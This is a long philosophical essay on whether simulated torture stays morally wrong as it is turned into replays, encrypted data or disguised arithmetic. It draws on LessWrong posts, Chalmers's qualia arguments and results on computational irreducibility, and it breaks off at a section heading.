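# The paradox of turning a process that matters morally into a computation that seems harmless

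## The puzzle and the ideas it rests on

A paradox in ethics and the philosophy of mind concerns simulated suffering. Simulating a person in agony seems wrong, and writing random numbers into a computer's memory seems harmless. Yet a programmer can apparently turn the first into the second with a few changes, none of which seems to make a moral difference. At least one of these impressions must be misleading, and people who have worked on the puzzle disagree about which.

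asr (2013), in *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, put the paradox in the form of five scenarios. The name is the pseudonym of a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and philosophy, and the post went up on 13 December 2013. A brain emulation is software that copies the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would.

Some related puzzles concern consciousness more than ethics. In *The Story of a Brain*, Zuboff imagined a rich young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath, connected to a machine that can induce any pattern of neural firing. In *Why you should believe John* (2007), ImperialViolet began with a computer that steps a simulated brain from one state to the next, and tried to derive a contradiction from the belief that a brain can run on a computer.

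### The five scenarios

The scenarios all involve a man called John Smith.

- A. Someone grabs Smith off the street, scans his brain, tortures him, and then restores his mind and body as though the torture had never happened.
- B. Someone scans Smith's brain and runs a detailed simulation of it under torture for ten seconds, over and over. With suitable hardware attached to the right simulated neurons, a bystander would hear screaming.
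- C. A computer has every timestep of that simulation on disk. It loads the timesteps into memory in order, and each overwrites the one before.
- D. The computer does the same with encrypted timesteps. The cipher is secure, and nobody has the key any longer.
- E. The computer does the same again, but a one-time pad replaces the cipher.

The cipher asr had in mind is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which scrambles data with a short secret key and needs the same key to unscramble them. asr stipulated that the key is much shorter than the stored brain state and that only one valid decryption exists. The scrambled bytes therefore still determine which brain state they encode, although no practical method would find it without the key. A one-time pad uses a random key as long as the data. The machine flips each bit of the data where the key has a 1 and leaves it alone where the key has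 a 0. Since each key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is each encrypted bit, whatever the original bit was. Without the key, the bytes in the last scenario have exactly the statistics of random noise.

For each step, asr gave a reason to think that nothing morally important changes. Inflicting pain is bad even if it leaves no record and no lasting consequence, so the torture is wrong. The differences between a supercomputer and neurons and synapses don't seem to matter morally, so the simulation should be equally wrong. The replay takes the simulated brain through the same sequence of states, with the same outputs, and encrypting the states only changes the data's format. But at the end of the sequence, a machine is repeatedly writing random bytes to memory, and asr could not believe that this matters morally. Either the torture was never immoral or there is a moral difference between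 two neighbouring scenarios, and asr found neither option appealing.

Several commenters pointed out that whoever sets up the replay from scratch must first run the simulation to get the stored states, and so has already done whatever was wrong in it. The puzzle remains if one asks only whether playing back an existing recording does anything further to Smith. The torture scenario has to be narrowed in a similar way. Kidnapping a man is wrong for reasons that have little to do with pain, and restoring him afterwards is meant to remove lasting harm and leave only the suffering. When a commenter asked whether the act in that scenario was wrong because it broke a duty, showed bad character or had bad consequences, asr answered that it was wrong for all three reasons, and that the wording deliberately avoided choosing among moral theories.

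By asr's estimate, none of this needs impossible machinery. A brain has about 120 trillion synapses. At one byte per synapse, each timestep takes 120 terabytes, and at one timestep per millisecond the machine must handle 120 petabytes a second. The ten seconds of torture would then take 10,000 timesteps and 1.2 exabytes. A commenter doubted that one byte can describe a synapse, and asr replied that the figure was only meant to give the order of magnitude. Even if it is far too low, the argument is unaffected, because it depends on what the steps change rather than how much data they involve.

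### Experience, moral status and computation

Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to be in a state, such as feeling pain. A person with a burnt hand has it, but a smoke alarm presumably doesn't, even though it also responds to fire. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that an act can be wrong because of how it affects that thing. Slashing a painting may wrong its owner or the people who would have enjoyed it, but not the painting itself. *Value of a Computational Process?* arrives at the idea that a computational process could be "valuable entirely for its own sake", whatever its effect on the rest of the world. Anyone who objects, for Smith's sake, to simulating Smith's torture is committed to something close to that idea.

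Most people move from consciousness to moral status without noticing the step, since they take torture to be bad because it hurts. The two ideas are distinct, and one can state the puzzle in terms of either. asr chose the moral version to make clear that the dispute is about more than terminology. "What does Smith experience?" can look like a question about how to use the word "experience", whereas "may I run this program?" needs an answer. A commenter restated the puzzle in terms of what to expect, a framing asr liked. Suppose you are Smith and your enemies are about to carry out one of the five scenarios. Should you expect to feel something different depending on how far down the list it is? The commenter thought it was at least coherent to care less and less about a system as it becomes less biological and more encrypted, but strange to suppose that the system contributes less and less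 to what you should expect to feel.

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for having a given mental state. On this view, if Smith's pain consists in his brain performing a certain computation, anything else that performs that computation is also in pain. Substrate independence is the more general claim that what a system is made of makes no difference to its mind if its organization is the same. A computational functionalist who grants that different materials can perform the same computation must accept substrate independence for the mental states in question. But someone can accept substrate independence without accepting computational functionalism. They might think that silicon would do as well as neurons, but that the organization that matters is a physical pattern of causes, which a program running on an ordinary computer might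 not reproduce. Both views also need an account of implementation, the relation between a physical process and the abstract computation it performs, and philosophers disagree about what that relation is.

One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. The image on a screen supervenes on the colours and positions of its pixels, because the image cannot change unless some pixel changes. Most moral philosophers think that moral facts supervene on other facts in the same way. If one act is wrong and another is permissible, the two acts must also differ in some other respect, such as who gets hurt. Supervenience alone does not settle which differences count. Philosophers can accept it whether they think that only carbon-based creatures can suffer or that the material is irrelevant.

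A later state depends counterfactually on an earlier one if changing the earlier state would have changed the later one. In the simulation of Smith's brain, the program calculates timestep 401 from timestep 400, so altering a simulated neuron at 400 would usually have changed the state at 401. In the replay, altering the contents of memory at timestep 400 makes no difference to timestep 401, because the machine loads 401 from the disk regardless. The simulation and the replay show the same states in the same order but differ in causal structure, meaning which parts and states cause which others. One commenter under asr's post considered this difference crucial, arguing that torture requires at least a causal chain from the torturer to the victim and that loading frames from a disk breaks the chain.

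### The argument in premises

With these terms in hand, the reasoning behind the five scenarios comes down to five premises.

1. The torture of Smith matters morally, because of its effect on him.
2. If two processes differ in whether they matter morally, or in how much, then they differ in some morally relevant feature.
3. The material in which a process takes place is not a morally relevant feature.
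4. Neither is the way in which a machine carries out a computation or encodes its states.
5. Writing the one-time-pad states to memory does not matter morally.

The contradiction also requires a description of the steps, which asr supplied in passing. Going from the torture to the simulation changes only the material, and going from the simulation to the replay changes only how the machine carries out the computation. Each of the two encryptions changes only how the machine encodes the states.

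Suppose premises 2, 3 and 4 are true and the description is accurate. The torture and the simulation differ only in material, which is irrelevant by premise 3, so by premise 2 they matter equally. The simulation and the replay differ only in how the machine carries out the computation, which is irrelevant by premise 4, so they also matter equally. The same reasoning applies to the step from the replay to the encryption with the lost key, and from there to the one-time pad. Because mattering equally is transitive, the torture matters exactly as much as writing the one-time-pad states. The torture matters by premise 1, so writing random-looking bytes must matter too, which contradicts premise 5.

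Someone who accepts the description of the steps has to give up at least one premise but can keep the other four, since any four are consistent with that description. Premise 2 is supervenience applied to this case, and few people want to reject it. Premise 3 extends substrate independence from minds to morals. Premise 4 is harder to place, because "the way in which a machine carries out a computation" is ambiguous. Two sorting methods carry out the same task in different ways, but reading an already sorted list off a disk is arguably not sorting at all. A computational functionalist can therefore accept premise 4 and still reject the argument at the replay step, by denying that the replay performs the computation. This reply disputes the description of the steps and is compatible with all five premises as general principles.

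### Invariance and heaps

An argument that moves by small steps from a clear case to its opposite can work in two different ways, and the literature on this puzzle often conflates them.

In an invariance argument, each step changes nothing relevant. Here, the claim is that the process matters exactly as much after each step as before it, from the torture to the simulation, from the simulation to the replay, and so on. If every step holds, the first and last processes matter equally, however long the chain is. asr's post contains an argument of this form, because the reasons it gives for the steps are that the material, the method and the data format are irrelevant, rather than slightly important.

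In a heap argument, each step changes a little. It is named after the ancient puzzle of the heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. If each of n steps changes m by at most d, the two ends can differ by up to n × d, so the steps being small doesn't show that the ends matter equally. For example, a thousand steps that each remove a thousandth of what matters remove all of it.

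asr's replies to commenters contain heap arguments as well. One of them concerns a computer that, at each timestep, chooses at random whether to calculate the next brain state or to read a stored copy of it. Smith's ten seconds contain 10,000 timesteps, so between the pure simulation and the pure replay there are mixtures with one stored timestep, two stored timesteps and so on up to 10,000. asr also noted that one can pass gradually from the plain replay to the encrypted one by varying the length of the key, and a commenter extended the series to the one-time pad, whose key is as long as the data. These continua make it hard to say where along the way the suffering stops. They do not show that it never stops, any more than the lack of a first moment of sleep shows that nobody sleeps.

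SquirrelInHell (2016), in *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, made both arguments in a single comment. The post, also on LessWrong, describes a person who wants to predict the results of torturing somebody for an hour and disguises the simulation by mixing in data about some rocks, which he subtracts at the end. SquirrelInHell first appealed to invariance, arguing that only the details of the calculation differ between the plain and disguised versions, so anyone whose moral verdict changes with those details is already being incoherent. SquirrelInHell then made a heap argument, inviting the reader to construct a continuous series of cases between any two versions and say "where exactly is the boundary?"

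Another user, hairyfigment, replied that consciousness comes in degrees, as everyone experiences when falling asleep. SquirrelInHell accepted the answer, marked the problem as solved and withdrew the argument. The reply answers the demand for a boundary, because something that fades doesn't need a sharp one. But it doesn't, alone, answer the appeal to invariance. If disguising the calculation changes nothing relevant, it can't lower the degree of consciousness either. SquirrelInHell eventually went further and held that spreading the information about the torture more thinly reduces its moral weight. This position denies that the disguise changes nothing relevant, and it needs a separate defence.

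Both forms also appear in Aguirre's story *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, in which a vengeful djinn simulates a human in agony and then improves the simulation step by step until only uncomputed mathematics is left. At one point the djinn wonders whether computing only a tenth of the timesteps makes the human suffer a tenth as much, a question for which an answer in degrees would be natural. At another point it reflects that rewriting the simulated state in different mathematical coordinates should have no physical effect. An answer in degrees doesn't help here, so the djinn must either find something that the rewriting does change or concede that the suffering is still present.

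The two forms therefore call for different replies. A critic of a heap argument can say that mattering fades along the series, or that its boundary is vague or impossible to locate, without naming the step at which the change occurs. A critic of an invariance argument has to identify a particular step and say what relevant feature it alters, or else revise the judgment about whether the process at one end of the series matters.

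### The possible exits

Commenters under the posts by asr and SquirrelInHell proposed most of the ways out that philosophers have considered since or before.

- Torture followed by perfect restoration is not wrong, so premise 1 is false.
- Moral facts do not supervene on anything else, and two processes can be alike in every relevant feature while only one of them matters.
- The material does matter, because only a living brain or something physically much like one can feel pain.
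- Computation is not sufficient for experience in any material, so two systems can perform the same computation and differ in what they feel.
- A mind exists only where each state brings about the next, so the simulation contains a victim and the replay does not.
- An experience occurs once however many times a machine goes through its states, so the replay adds nothing to the original simulation.
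- The mind lies in the encrypted bits and the key taken together, so losing the key destroys it.
- Losing a short key merely hides the mind, and the change comes with the one-time pad, under which the same bytes could equally well encode a happy brain.
- Writing the one-time-pad states to memory matters morally after all, so premise 5 is false.
- Mattering comes in degrees and declines along the sequence.
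- The wrong lies in the cruelty of the person who runs the process and not in any effect on a victim.
- Moral intuition is unreliable about cases this far from ordinary life, so the pull of the individual premises is weak evidence for any of them.

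## How a simulated mind is rewritten as unrelated arithmetic

The replay in asr's scenarios only repeats states that somebody has already calculated. Two other constructions start from a person's present state and produce a result that nobody knew beforehand, so their users can't say that any harm was already done. One adds irrelevant data to the victim's state and removes that data at the end. The other changes the coordinates of the state so that a machine can jump to a late moment without going through the earlier ones.

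### Adding rocks to the victim

In *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, SquirrelInHell imagines somebody who uses simulations to make decisions. He takes a snapshot of a person and her surroundings. For each action he might take, he adds that action to the snapshot and simulates the physics of the next hour. He then uses a formula to reduce the final state to a 32-bit score and discards everything else. Some of the actions involve torturing the person for the whole hour. He is very unlikely to choose these actions, but he still simulates them to score them.

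*Nonperson Predicates*, another LessWrong post, describes the same danger in an AI that models the people around it, since a good enough model of a person may itself be a person. The post proposes looking for tests that certify that a model is not a person, but acknowledges that it offers no nontrivial one.

SquirrelInHell's disguised version takes a few more operations:

1. Take a second snapshot, the same size as the first, of a region that contains only inanimate objects such as rocks.
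2. Add the two snapshots, component by component.
3. Simulate an hour of physics on the rocks alone.
4. Simulate an hour of physics on the sum.
5. Subtract the first result from the second, and score the difference.

The sum describes nothing that anyone could build, and SquirrelInHell calls it garbage from the point of view of physics. Neither run looks like a simulation of the person.

A small example shows why the score is still correct. Suppose a snapshot is two numbers, such as a position x and a speed y, and one timestep is F(x, y) = (x + y, y). If the victim's snapshot is (3, 1) and the rocks' snapshot is (5, 2), their sum is (8, 3).

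- F(8, 3) = (11, 3)
- F(5, 2) = (7, 2)
- (11, 3) − (7, 2) = (4, 1)

Running the victim alone gives F(3, 1) = (4, 1), the same answer. After ten steps, the sum is at (38, 3) and the rocks are at (25, 2). The difference is (13, 1), which is again where the victim alone would be.

The subtraction works because F is linear, meaning that F(a + b) = F(a) + F(b) for any two snapshots a and b. It would fail if F squared its input, because squaring is not linear. If the victim's state is 3 and the rocks' state is 5, squaring their sum gives 64. Subtracting the rocks' square, 25, leaves 39, but the victim's true next state is 9. The extra 30 is the cross term 2ab in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². To remove it, the machine would have to multiply the rocks' number by the victim's, so the calculation would again use the victim's state.

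A commenter made a similar point about a house and a bomb. If you simulate both for an hour and then delete the bomb's components, you don't get the house as it would have been without the bomb. SquirrelInHell replied that this objection was aimed at the wrong level, since the construction only needs the operation that calculates later snapshots from earlier ones to be linear, as a Fourier transform is.

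Ordinary simulations of brains fail that condition too. A neuron that fires only when its input reaches 10 doesn't fire at an input of 6, but it does fire when two such inputs are added. SquirrelInHell treated linearity as a simplification and suggested that other operations could replace addition, such as guessing the result and checking only small parts of it. The post doesn't develop any of these alternatives, so applying the argument to real minds depends on finding a setting in which their dynamics are linear.

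### Two worlds in one sum

In quantum mechanics, a state assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to every configuration a system could be in. The Schrödinger equation, which determines how the amplitudes change, is linear, so adding two states and evolving the sum gives the same result as evolving each state and then adding. This holds even for neurons with thresholds, because the addition combines amplitudes, not voltages or positions.

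The squaring rule can illustrate this. Each whole number gets its own slot in a long list. A 1 in slot 3 represents the victim and a 1 in slot 5 represents the rocks, with zeros everywhere else. A timestep moves whatever is in slot n to slot n², which is a linear rule on lists. Adding the victim's list to the rocks' list gives a 1 in slots 3 and 5, and after a step the 1s are in slots 9 and 25. Subtracting the evolved rocks leaves a 1 in slot 9, the victim's correct next state. Any deterministic rule can be made linear in this way, though the list needs a slot for every possible state.

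But in the quantum version, the victim and the rocks no longer mix. Several commenters objected that this version simulates two worlds in parallel, and one compared it to the many-worlds interpretation, in which the branches of a quantum state are separate and equally real. If that is right, the sum contains an hour of torture and an hour of rocks, and it's hard to see why the rocks would make the torture matter less.

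SquirrelInHell foresaw some of this and wrote that the two snapshots would need to be entangled enough that the computation on their sum couldn't be split trivially. A change of coordinates can spread both snapshots over the same slots, so that nobody looking at the list could tell them apart. But because the evolution is linear, the evolved sum is still the evolved victim plus the evolved rocks. The construction depends on this linearity to give the right answer, which also keeps the two histories independent.

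Another commenter objected that nobody can take a snapshot of amplitudes. Measuring a single system does not reveal all its amplitudes, so this version could not start from a scan of a real person. But it could start from a made-up quantum state, so the objection is about practicality and leaves the moral question open.

### Getting the victim back by subtraction

In the example with F, the numbers mix, and no part of (8, 3) is reserved for the victim. But one commenter pointed out that anyone can recover the victim's state at any point by subtracting the rocks' current state from the sum's. The commenter concluded that the disguised simulation is exactly as wrong as the plain one. Another commenter compared the addition to moving someone ten metres to the left, which doesn't stop them from being a mind.

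Any pair of numbers can be recovered from (8, 3) by subtracting some other pair, so it is not enough that the victim's state can be recovered this way. Subtracting (5, 2) gives the victim's state, but subtracting (8, 2) gives (0, 1), which might be somebody else's. The rocks are special because their states follow from a rule and a starting snapshot that were both available in advance, so it is possible to work out what to subtract without knowing what happens to the victim.

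*The Cacophony Hypothesis*, also on LessWrong, proposes a test that separates these cases. A legitimate computation of a fact should make that fact easier to calculate than it would be from scratch. If someone claims that a pebble simulates your friend Alice under a suitable interpretation, they must already have simulated Alice separately to write that interpretation down, so the pebble doesn't make the calculation easier. The rock sum passes the test because, after ten steps, one subtraction turns (38, 3) and (25, 2) into the victim's state without repeating those steps.

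The sum also reacts to changes as the victim would. If the victim had started at (3, 2) rather than (3, 1), the sum would have started at (8, 4) and moved to (12, 4) rather than (11, 3), a difference of (1, 1). The victim alone would have moved to (5, 2) rather than (4, 1), which is the same difference. So the rock sum can't be excused, as the replay might be, on the grounds that its states don't produce one another.

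One commenter suggested that whether a string of bits contains a mind might not be computable from the bits alone. Copyright is similar, because whether it covers the bits can depend on where they came from. SquirrelInHell found this perspective new but felt that locating consciousness outside the bits would avoid giving an answer.

SquirrelInHell replied to the subtraction objection by supposing instead that some operation transforms the data irreversibly, so that the machine still gets its answer but nobody can recover the original states. A commenter responded that the objection relied only on linearity, which SquirrelInHell was already assuming, and not on reversibility. This is a good reply if the new operation is still a kind of addition, but an irreversible operation might not be.

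For example, suppose the machine keeps only whether each number is odd or even. The victim (3, 1) becomes (odd, odd), and one step of F turns this into (even, odd). This correctly shows that x ends up even, since the true state is (4, 1). But we can't recover (3, 1) from the record, because (5, 7) would have produced the same one. The machine avoids simulating most of the victim by discarding most of the victim's state.

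One commenter noted that you can think about how somebody would feel under torture and get the right answer without doing anything wrong. Another replied that such a mental model is extremely abstract and has little or no moral weight, unlike the calculation of a precise state of mind. The irreversible variant can be judged in the same way. If the operation discards only details that make no difference to the mind, the mind is still there. If it discards more, the machine no longer simulates the victim, so its harmlessness is not a paradox. Homomorphic encryption, which commenters also brought up, needs a different answer because it hides the states without discarding them.

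### The djinn's change of basis

The djinn in Aguirre's story doesn't know what computation a human brain performs, so it simulates the matter in the brain, confident that this will reproduce the computation. To be safe, it uses quantum mechanics rather than classical physics. At first it keeps cutting the quantum state down to a single branch, but it has no good rule for when to do so. It decides to keep all the branches, since that only means more suffering. Without the cuts, the evolution is linear from beginning to end, which makes a shortcut possible.

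The djinn rewrites the human's state as a sum of states of definite energy, each with a complex number as its weight. The energy states don't change over time, but each weight rotates at its own constant rate. To find the human's state at any later time, the djinn works out how far each weight has rotated and adds the weighted states together again.

The same trick works on pairs of ordinary numbers. Let a timestep turn (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y), which is multiplication by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The starting pair is (1, 0).

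| Step | State | x + y | x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | 81 | 1 |
| 5 | (122, 121) | 243 | 1 |

Each step triples the sum x + y and leaves the difference x − y unchanged. Diagonalizing the matrix means finding coordinates like these, in which each number changes independently of the others. After t steps the sum is 3^t and the difference is 1, so the state is ((3^t + 1)/2, (3^t − 1)/2). For t = 5, 3^t is 243, so the formula gives (122, 121) directly.

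In the quantum case, a rotation replaces the tripling. A weight that turns 30 degrees per step has turned 150 degrees after five steps and 30,000 degrees after a thousand, which is 83 full turns plus 120 degrees.

### Where the omitted steps went

Sometimes the rewritten computation still contains the original steps. A machine that calculates 3^5 by repeated multiplication gets 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243, which are the sums in the table. Because the difference is always 1, each sum determines the whole state at its step, so the machine has gone through every original step under another description.

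Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, uses powers of 3 as an example of a calculation that passes through some of the earlier values but not necessarily all of them. Repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243. A quicker method squares 3 to get 9, squares 9 to get 81, and multiplies by 3 to get 243, skipping 27. For the thousandth power, this method takes 14 multiplications instead of 999. If each step is a rotation by the same angle, the machine multiplies that angle by the number of steps, and the states in between don't occur in any form.

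Zwirn also distinguishes the speed of a calculation from the path it takes. You can calculate 5! as 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, which produces 3! = 6 and 4! = 24 along the way. You can also multiply 5 × 3 = 15 and 4 × 2 = 8, then 15 × 8 = 120. Both methods take three multiplications, but the second never produces 6 or 24. Similarly, a machine could take as long as an ordinary simulation of an hour of torture without going through the victim's states.

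Even if the intermediate states really don't occur, the final state is still correct and includes memories of the torture. One could say the victim remembers something that never happened, like a patient who wakes from surgery with a false memory of pain. A commenter under the rock-sum post was willing to accept something like this, reasoning that physics was not set up to require torture, so a calculation that can't occur in nature might reach the answer without any. The commenter still found the idea suspicious.

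The djinn, which wants the suffering to be real, looks for the moment when the suffering begins. It considers the moment when it diagonalizes the matrix, or one step before it finishes. But diagonalizing depends on the laws of motion, not on anyone's state. The coordinates x + y and x − y also work for a system that starts at (0, 1) and reaches (121, 122) at step five. Under the same laws, the same set of energy states can describe a human in agony and a happy one. Only the weights distinguish them, and the weights are the starting state in new coordinates.

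This leaves the djinn thinking that choosing a starting state and laws of motion is enough, without any computation. It then imagines a slightly different state in which the human is extremely happy, and worries that it has just created a great deal of happiness. In *On Not Simulating a Universe*, Kochanski accepts something close to this, arguing that nothing changes for the people inside a simulated universe if nobody ever runs the simulation. If he is right, running it can't be what harms them, and the original objection to simulating a person in agony loses its basis.

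The other possibility is that the suffering depends on which later states the djinn evaluates. Gaps between those states can't alone rule out suffering, since every simulation that advances in timesteps has gaps. asr's simulation takes one step per millisecond and computes nothing in between, and the djinn's gaps of seconds or minutes differ only in length.

Another difference is that the djinn's states don't cause one another, even if it evaluates every step. Suppose a fault at step four changes (41, 40) to (41, 41). A machine that goes step by step will next reach (123, 123), but the djinn's formula will still give (122, 121), because it calculates each state directly from the starting state. The djinn's states are not a mere recording, though, because they all depend on the starting state.

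### What a shortcut would cost

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a computer calculates the state of a simulated man, Paul Durham, ten seconds ahead, then fills in the missing seconds backwards. *Dust*, a web page about the novel, objects that nobody could calculate a final state that includes memories without calculating the states that produced those memories. Egan largely agrees in *The Dust Theory*. He says such a jump would almost certainly require thousands of intermediate states, and that he wrote the scenes because they were the simplest way to dramatize his idea.

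Egan also describes a version that would work. The programmer declares the ordinary representation of the simulated man "canonical" and computes the intermediate states in some obscure alternative. The official record would then skip ten seconds, but the states would still occur in the alternative representation, much as they do in the rock sum.

Some programs skip steps. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours, and an algorithm called Hashlife can advance the grid many steps at once. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so an 8-by-8 block fully determines its central 4-by-4 block two steps later. Hashlife stores these results, reuses them whenever the same block appears, and combines them to make longer jumps for larger blocks. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr asks whether this makes Hashlife unsuitable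 for simulating self-aware creatures or shows that simulations needn't be run at all. Hashlife gains its speed from repeated blocks, and Egan doubts that it would help simulate a human body, because Life configurations that perform complex computations are unlikely to benefit much.

The general idea behind these doubts is computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if the only way to find its nth state is to go through the earlier ones. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that this definition is fragile, since a process should still count as irreducible if slightly different steps could also lead to its nth state. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, gave a more robust definition and proved that computing the nth state of an irreducible process can't be faster than simulating the process.

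Zwirn's later version defines what counts as going through an earlier state. The machine can write down either the state itself or something that a short program can turn into the state in roughly the time an average step takes. If a brain is strongly irreducible in this sense, any machine that correctly predicts the brain's state at the end of the hour must produce each intermediate state or something close to it.

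Nobody has shown that brains are irreducible in this sense. Zwirn offers two functions as good candidates for strong irreducibility but doesn't prove it for either. He also cites Reisinger and colleagues, who rewrote a game with reducible rules as an equivalent game that appears irreducible. This suggests that irreducibility may depend on how one represents a problem. He notes that Israeli and Goldenfeld could predict coarse features of some apparently irreducible systems, though not their fine detail.

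The results are firmer for quantum systems. The matrix has a row for each of the system's N basic states, and N is already about 10^15 for 50 particles with two possible states each. Standard methods take around N³ operations to diagonalize such a matrix, while one ordinary step takes at most about N², so diagonalizing takes at least as much computation as N steps. At one step per millisecond, N steps for those 50 particles would cover more than 30,000 years. For the djinn's human, N is 10 raised to a thirty-digit power.

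A quantum computer might avoid writing out the matrix, but it would still need precise energies. The energies set the rates at which the weights rotate, so an error of 0.01 degrees per step grows to 10 degrees after a thousand steps. "Fast-forwarding" a system means simulating it for a time t with far fewer than t operations. Atia and Aharonov (2016) proved in *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* that this is possible if and only if one can efficiently measure the system's energy to very high precision.

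Some systems allow it, including particles that move without interacting and systems whose energy is a sum of terms that don't disturb one another. But Atia and Aharonov showed that no general method works for all physically realizable systems unless quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem that a computer with modest memory and unlimited time can solve, which few experts believe. *Lower Bounds for Unitary Property Testing with Proofs and Advice* (2024) shows that, in general, the number of calls to a system's description needed to simulate it for time t grows at least in proportion to t.

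These theorems describe what happens in general and as systems grow. *Variational Fast Forwarding for Quantum Simulation Beyond the Coherence Time* (2019) cautions that such results do not apply directly to systems of a fixed, finite size. The theorems make a shortcut for one brain over ten seconds look very unlikely, but they don't prove that none exists.

### Scoring the hour and not only its end

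One commenter thought that SquirrelInHell's decision-maker was calculating the wrong thing. The commenter argued that a score based on the final state can't measure how bad an action is, because two actions that lead to the same final state are not equally good if only one of them involves torture. The commenter's example was torturing somebody and then erasing the memory. SquirrelInHell agreed, and added that the puzzle would make no sense otherwise, since there would be no reason to avoid what happens in between if it didn't matter.

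The objection limits the uses of the constructions. The final state is enough to show whether the victim will reveal a password, but measuring how much she will suffer requires scoring the whole hour. With the rock sum, the obvious method is to subtract the rocks at every timestep and score what remains. This puts the victim's undisguised states in memory one after another, which defeats the purpose of adding the rocks.

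A linear score would avoid this problem. Suppose the score is just x. After one step of F, the sum scores 11 and the rocks score 7, so the victim scores 11 − 7 = 4, and the machine never has to write down (4, 1). The djinn could even add up the scores over several steps without computing any of the individual states. In its example, the values of x from step zero to step five add up to ((3^6 − 1)/2 + 6)/2 = 185.

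The commenter denied that value is linear, and suffering almost certainly isn't linear either. If it were, doubling every number in the victim's snapshot would double her suffering, even though the doubled snapshot might not describe a person. SquirrelInHell came to think that nobody can find out how the world looks after torture without generating information that approximates a simulation of the torture. This would follow if people were irreducible in Zwirn's strong sense, but without a proof of that, it remains a conjecture.

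## Whether the material matters

The first step in asr's sequence moves the torture from Smith's brain to a computer. Premise 3 allows this step as long as only the material changes. A critic can reject the step by denying premise 3 and holding that pain needs a particular kind of matter, or by accepting premise 3 but denying that a computer keeps everything else the same.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

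The best-known case for substrate independence is in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995). He defended a principle of organizational invariance, which says that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system has the same experiences. A system's functional organization is the pattern of causes among its components. You specify it by listing the components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on inputs and on the earlier states of all the components. You don't need to mention what the components are made of. The description has to be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thought a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain would probably be enough.

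The principle supports the step from the brain to the simulation, but not the step to the replay, whose timesteps don't depend on one another.

"Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a pain hurts. Chalmers's main example was somebody watching a basketball game, but his argument works equally well for Smith. In Smith's case, a surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input as the neuron would have. She then replaces the rest one by one.

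1. Assume that the resulting silicon Smith feels nothing.
2. Every system in the series has the same functional organization as Smith.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single replacement or fades over many.
4. It doesn't vanish at a single replacement, because that would require a sudden jump unlike anything else in the laws of nature.
5. If it fades, some systems in the middle are conscious and rational but badly wrong about what they feel.
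6. Conscious, rational beings whose faculties are working properly are not that wrong about what they feel.
7. So the assumption is false, and the silicon Smith does feel something.

The fifth premise depends on the second. With half his brain replaced by chips, Smith screams and begs exactly as the original Smith would. If what someone judges depends on functional organization, he also judges that he is in agony, though by assumption he might feel only a twinge. In that case, the chips would have reduced his pain without his being able to tell.

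John Searle, a philosopher who rejected functionalism, imagined the middle of the series differently. In a passage from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that Chalmers quotes, a patient realizes he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain could account for this horror, because the remaining neurons behave exactly as before and Searle wouldn't want to say that the chips are doing the patient's new thinking.

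People with blindness denial believe they can see when they probably can't, which looks like a counterexample to the sixth premise. Chalmers answered that their reasoning is impaired, whereas the half-replaced person reasons as well as anyone. He also denied that his argument is a heap argument, because he allowed that experience could fade by degrees and objected only to what the intermediate cases would be like. He accepted that fading qualia are conceivable, but argued that they are implausible in the actual world.

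### Switching between two circuits

Even if the silicon Smith feels something, it might not feel what Smith feels. This matters morally, because a copy that felt pleasure when Smith felt pain wouldn't be a torture victim.

Chalmers's second argument addresses this possibility with colours. Suppose you see red, your silicon copy sees blue, and your brain is replaced in ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Suppose the silicon circuit that distinguishes those two stages is installed in your head next to the neurons it would replace, with a switch that determines which is connected to the rest of your brain. Flipping the switch should make your experience noticeably bluer. But because both circuits do the same job, you'll carry on as though nothing had happened. If the switch is flipped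 repeatedly, your qualia will "dance" without your noticing. Chalmers found it very implausible that someone could pay full attention to such a change and miss it.

He added that if experience depended on more than functional organization, our own qualia might be dancing all the time, since the atoms in our brains change constantly while the neurons keep working the same way. Anyone who says that the material matters therefore has to explain why replacing a neuron with silicon changes experience while replacing its molecules doesn't.

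The argument can't exclude slight differences, such as between two nearly identical shades of red, or differences at the edge of attention. It also doesn't apply to copies with different histories, because a switch doesn't change anyone's past. Chalmers found none of these possibilities attractive, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that Chalmers has since come to consider fading qualia the stronger of the two arguments.

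To get from a brain made of chips to a program, Chalmers imagined tiny people in place of the neurons. They gradually take over one another's jobs, writing down the state of each component, until one person does everything with a stack of notes. A processor that looks up and updates the stored states of neurons works in much the same way. Chalmers claimed that experience would survive if the causal organization did, even among marks on paper. But the notes have to affect one another as the neurons did, and whether the contents of a computer's memory do so depends on one's account of what it takes to implement a computation.

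### A series with no definite middle

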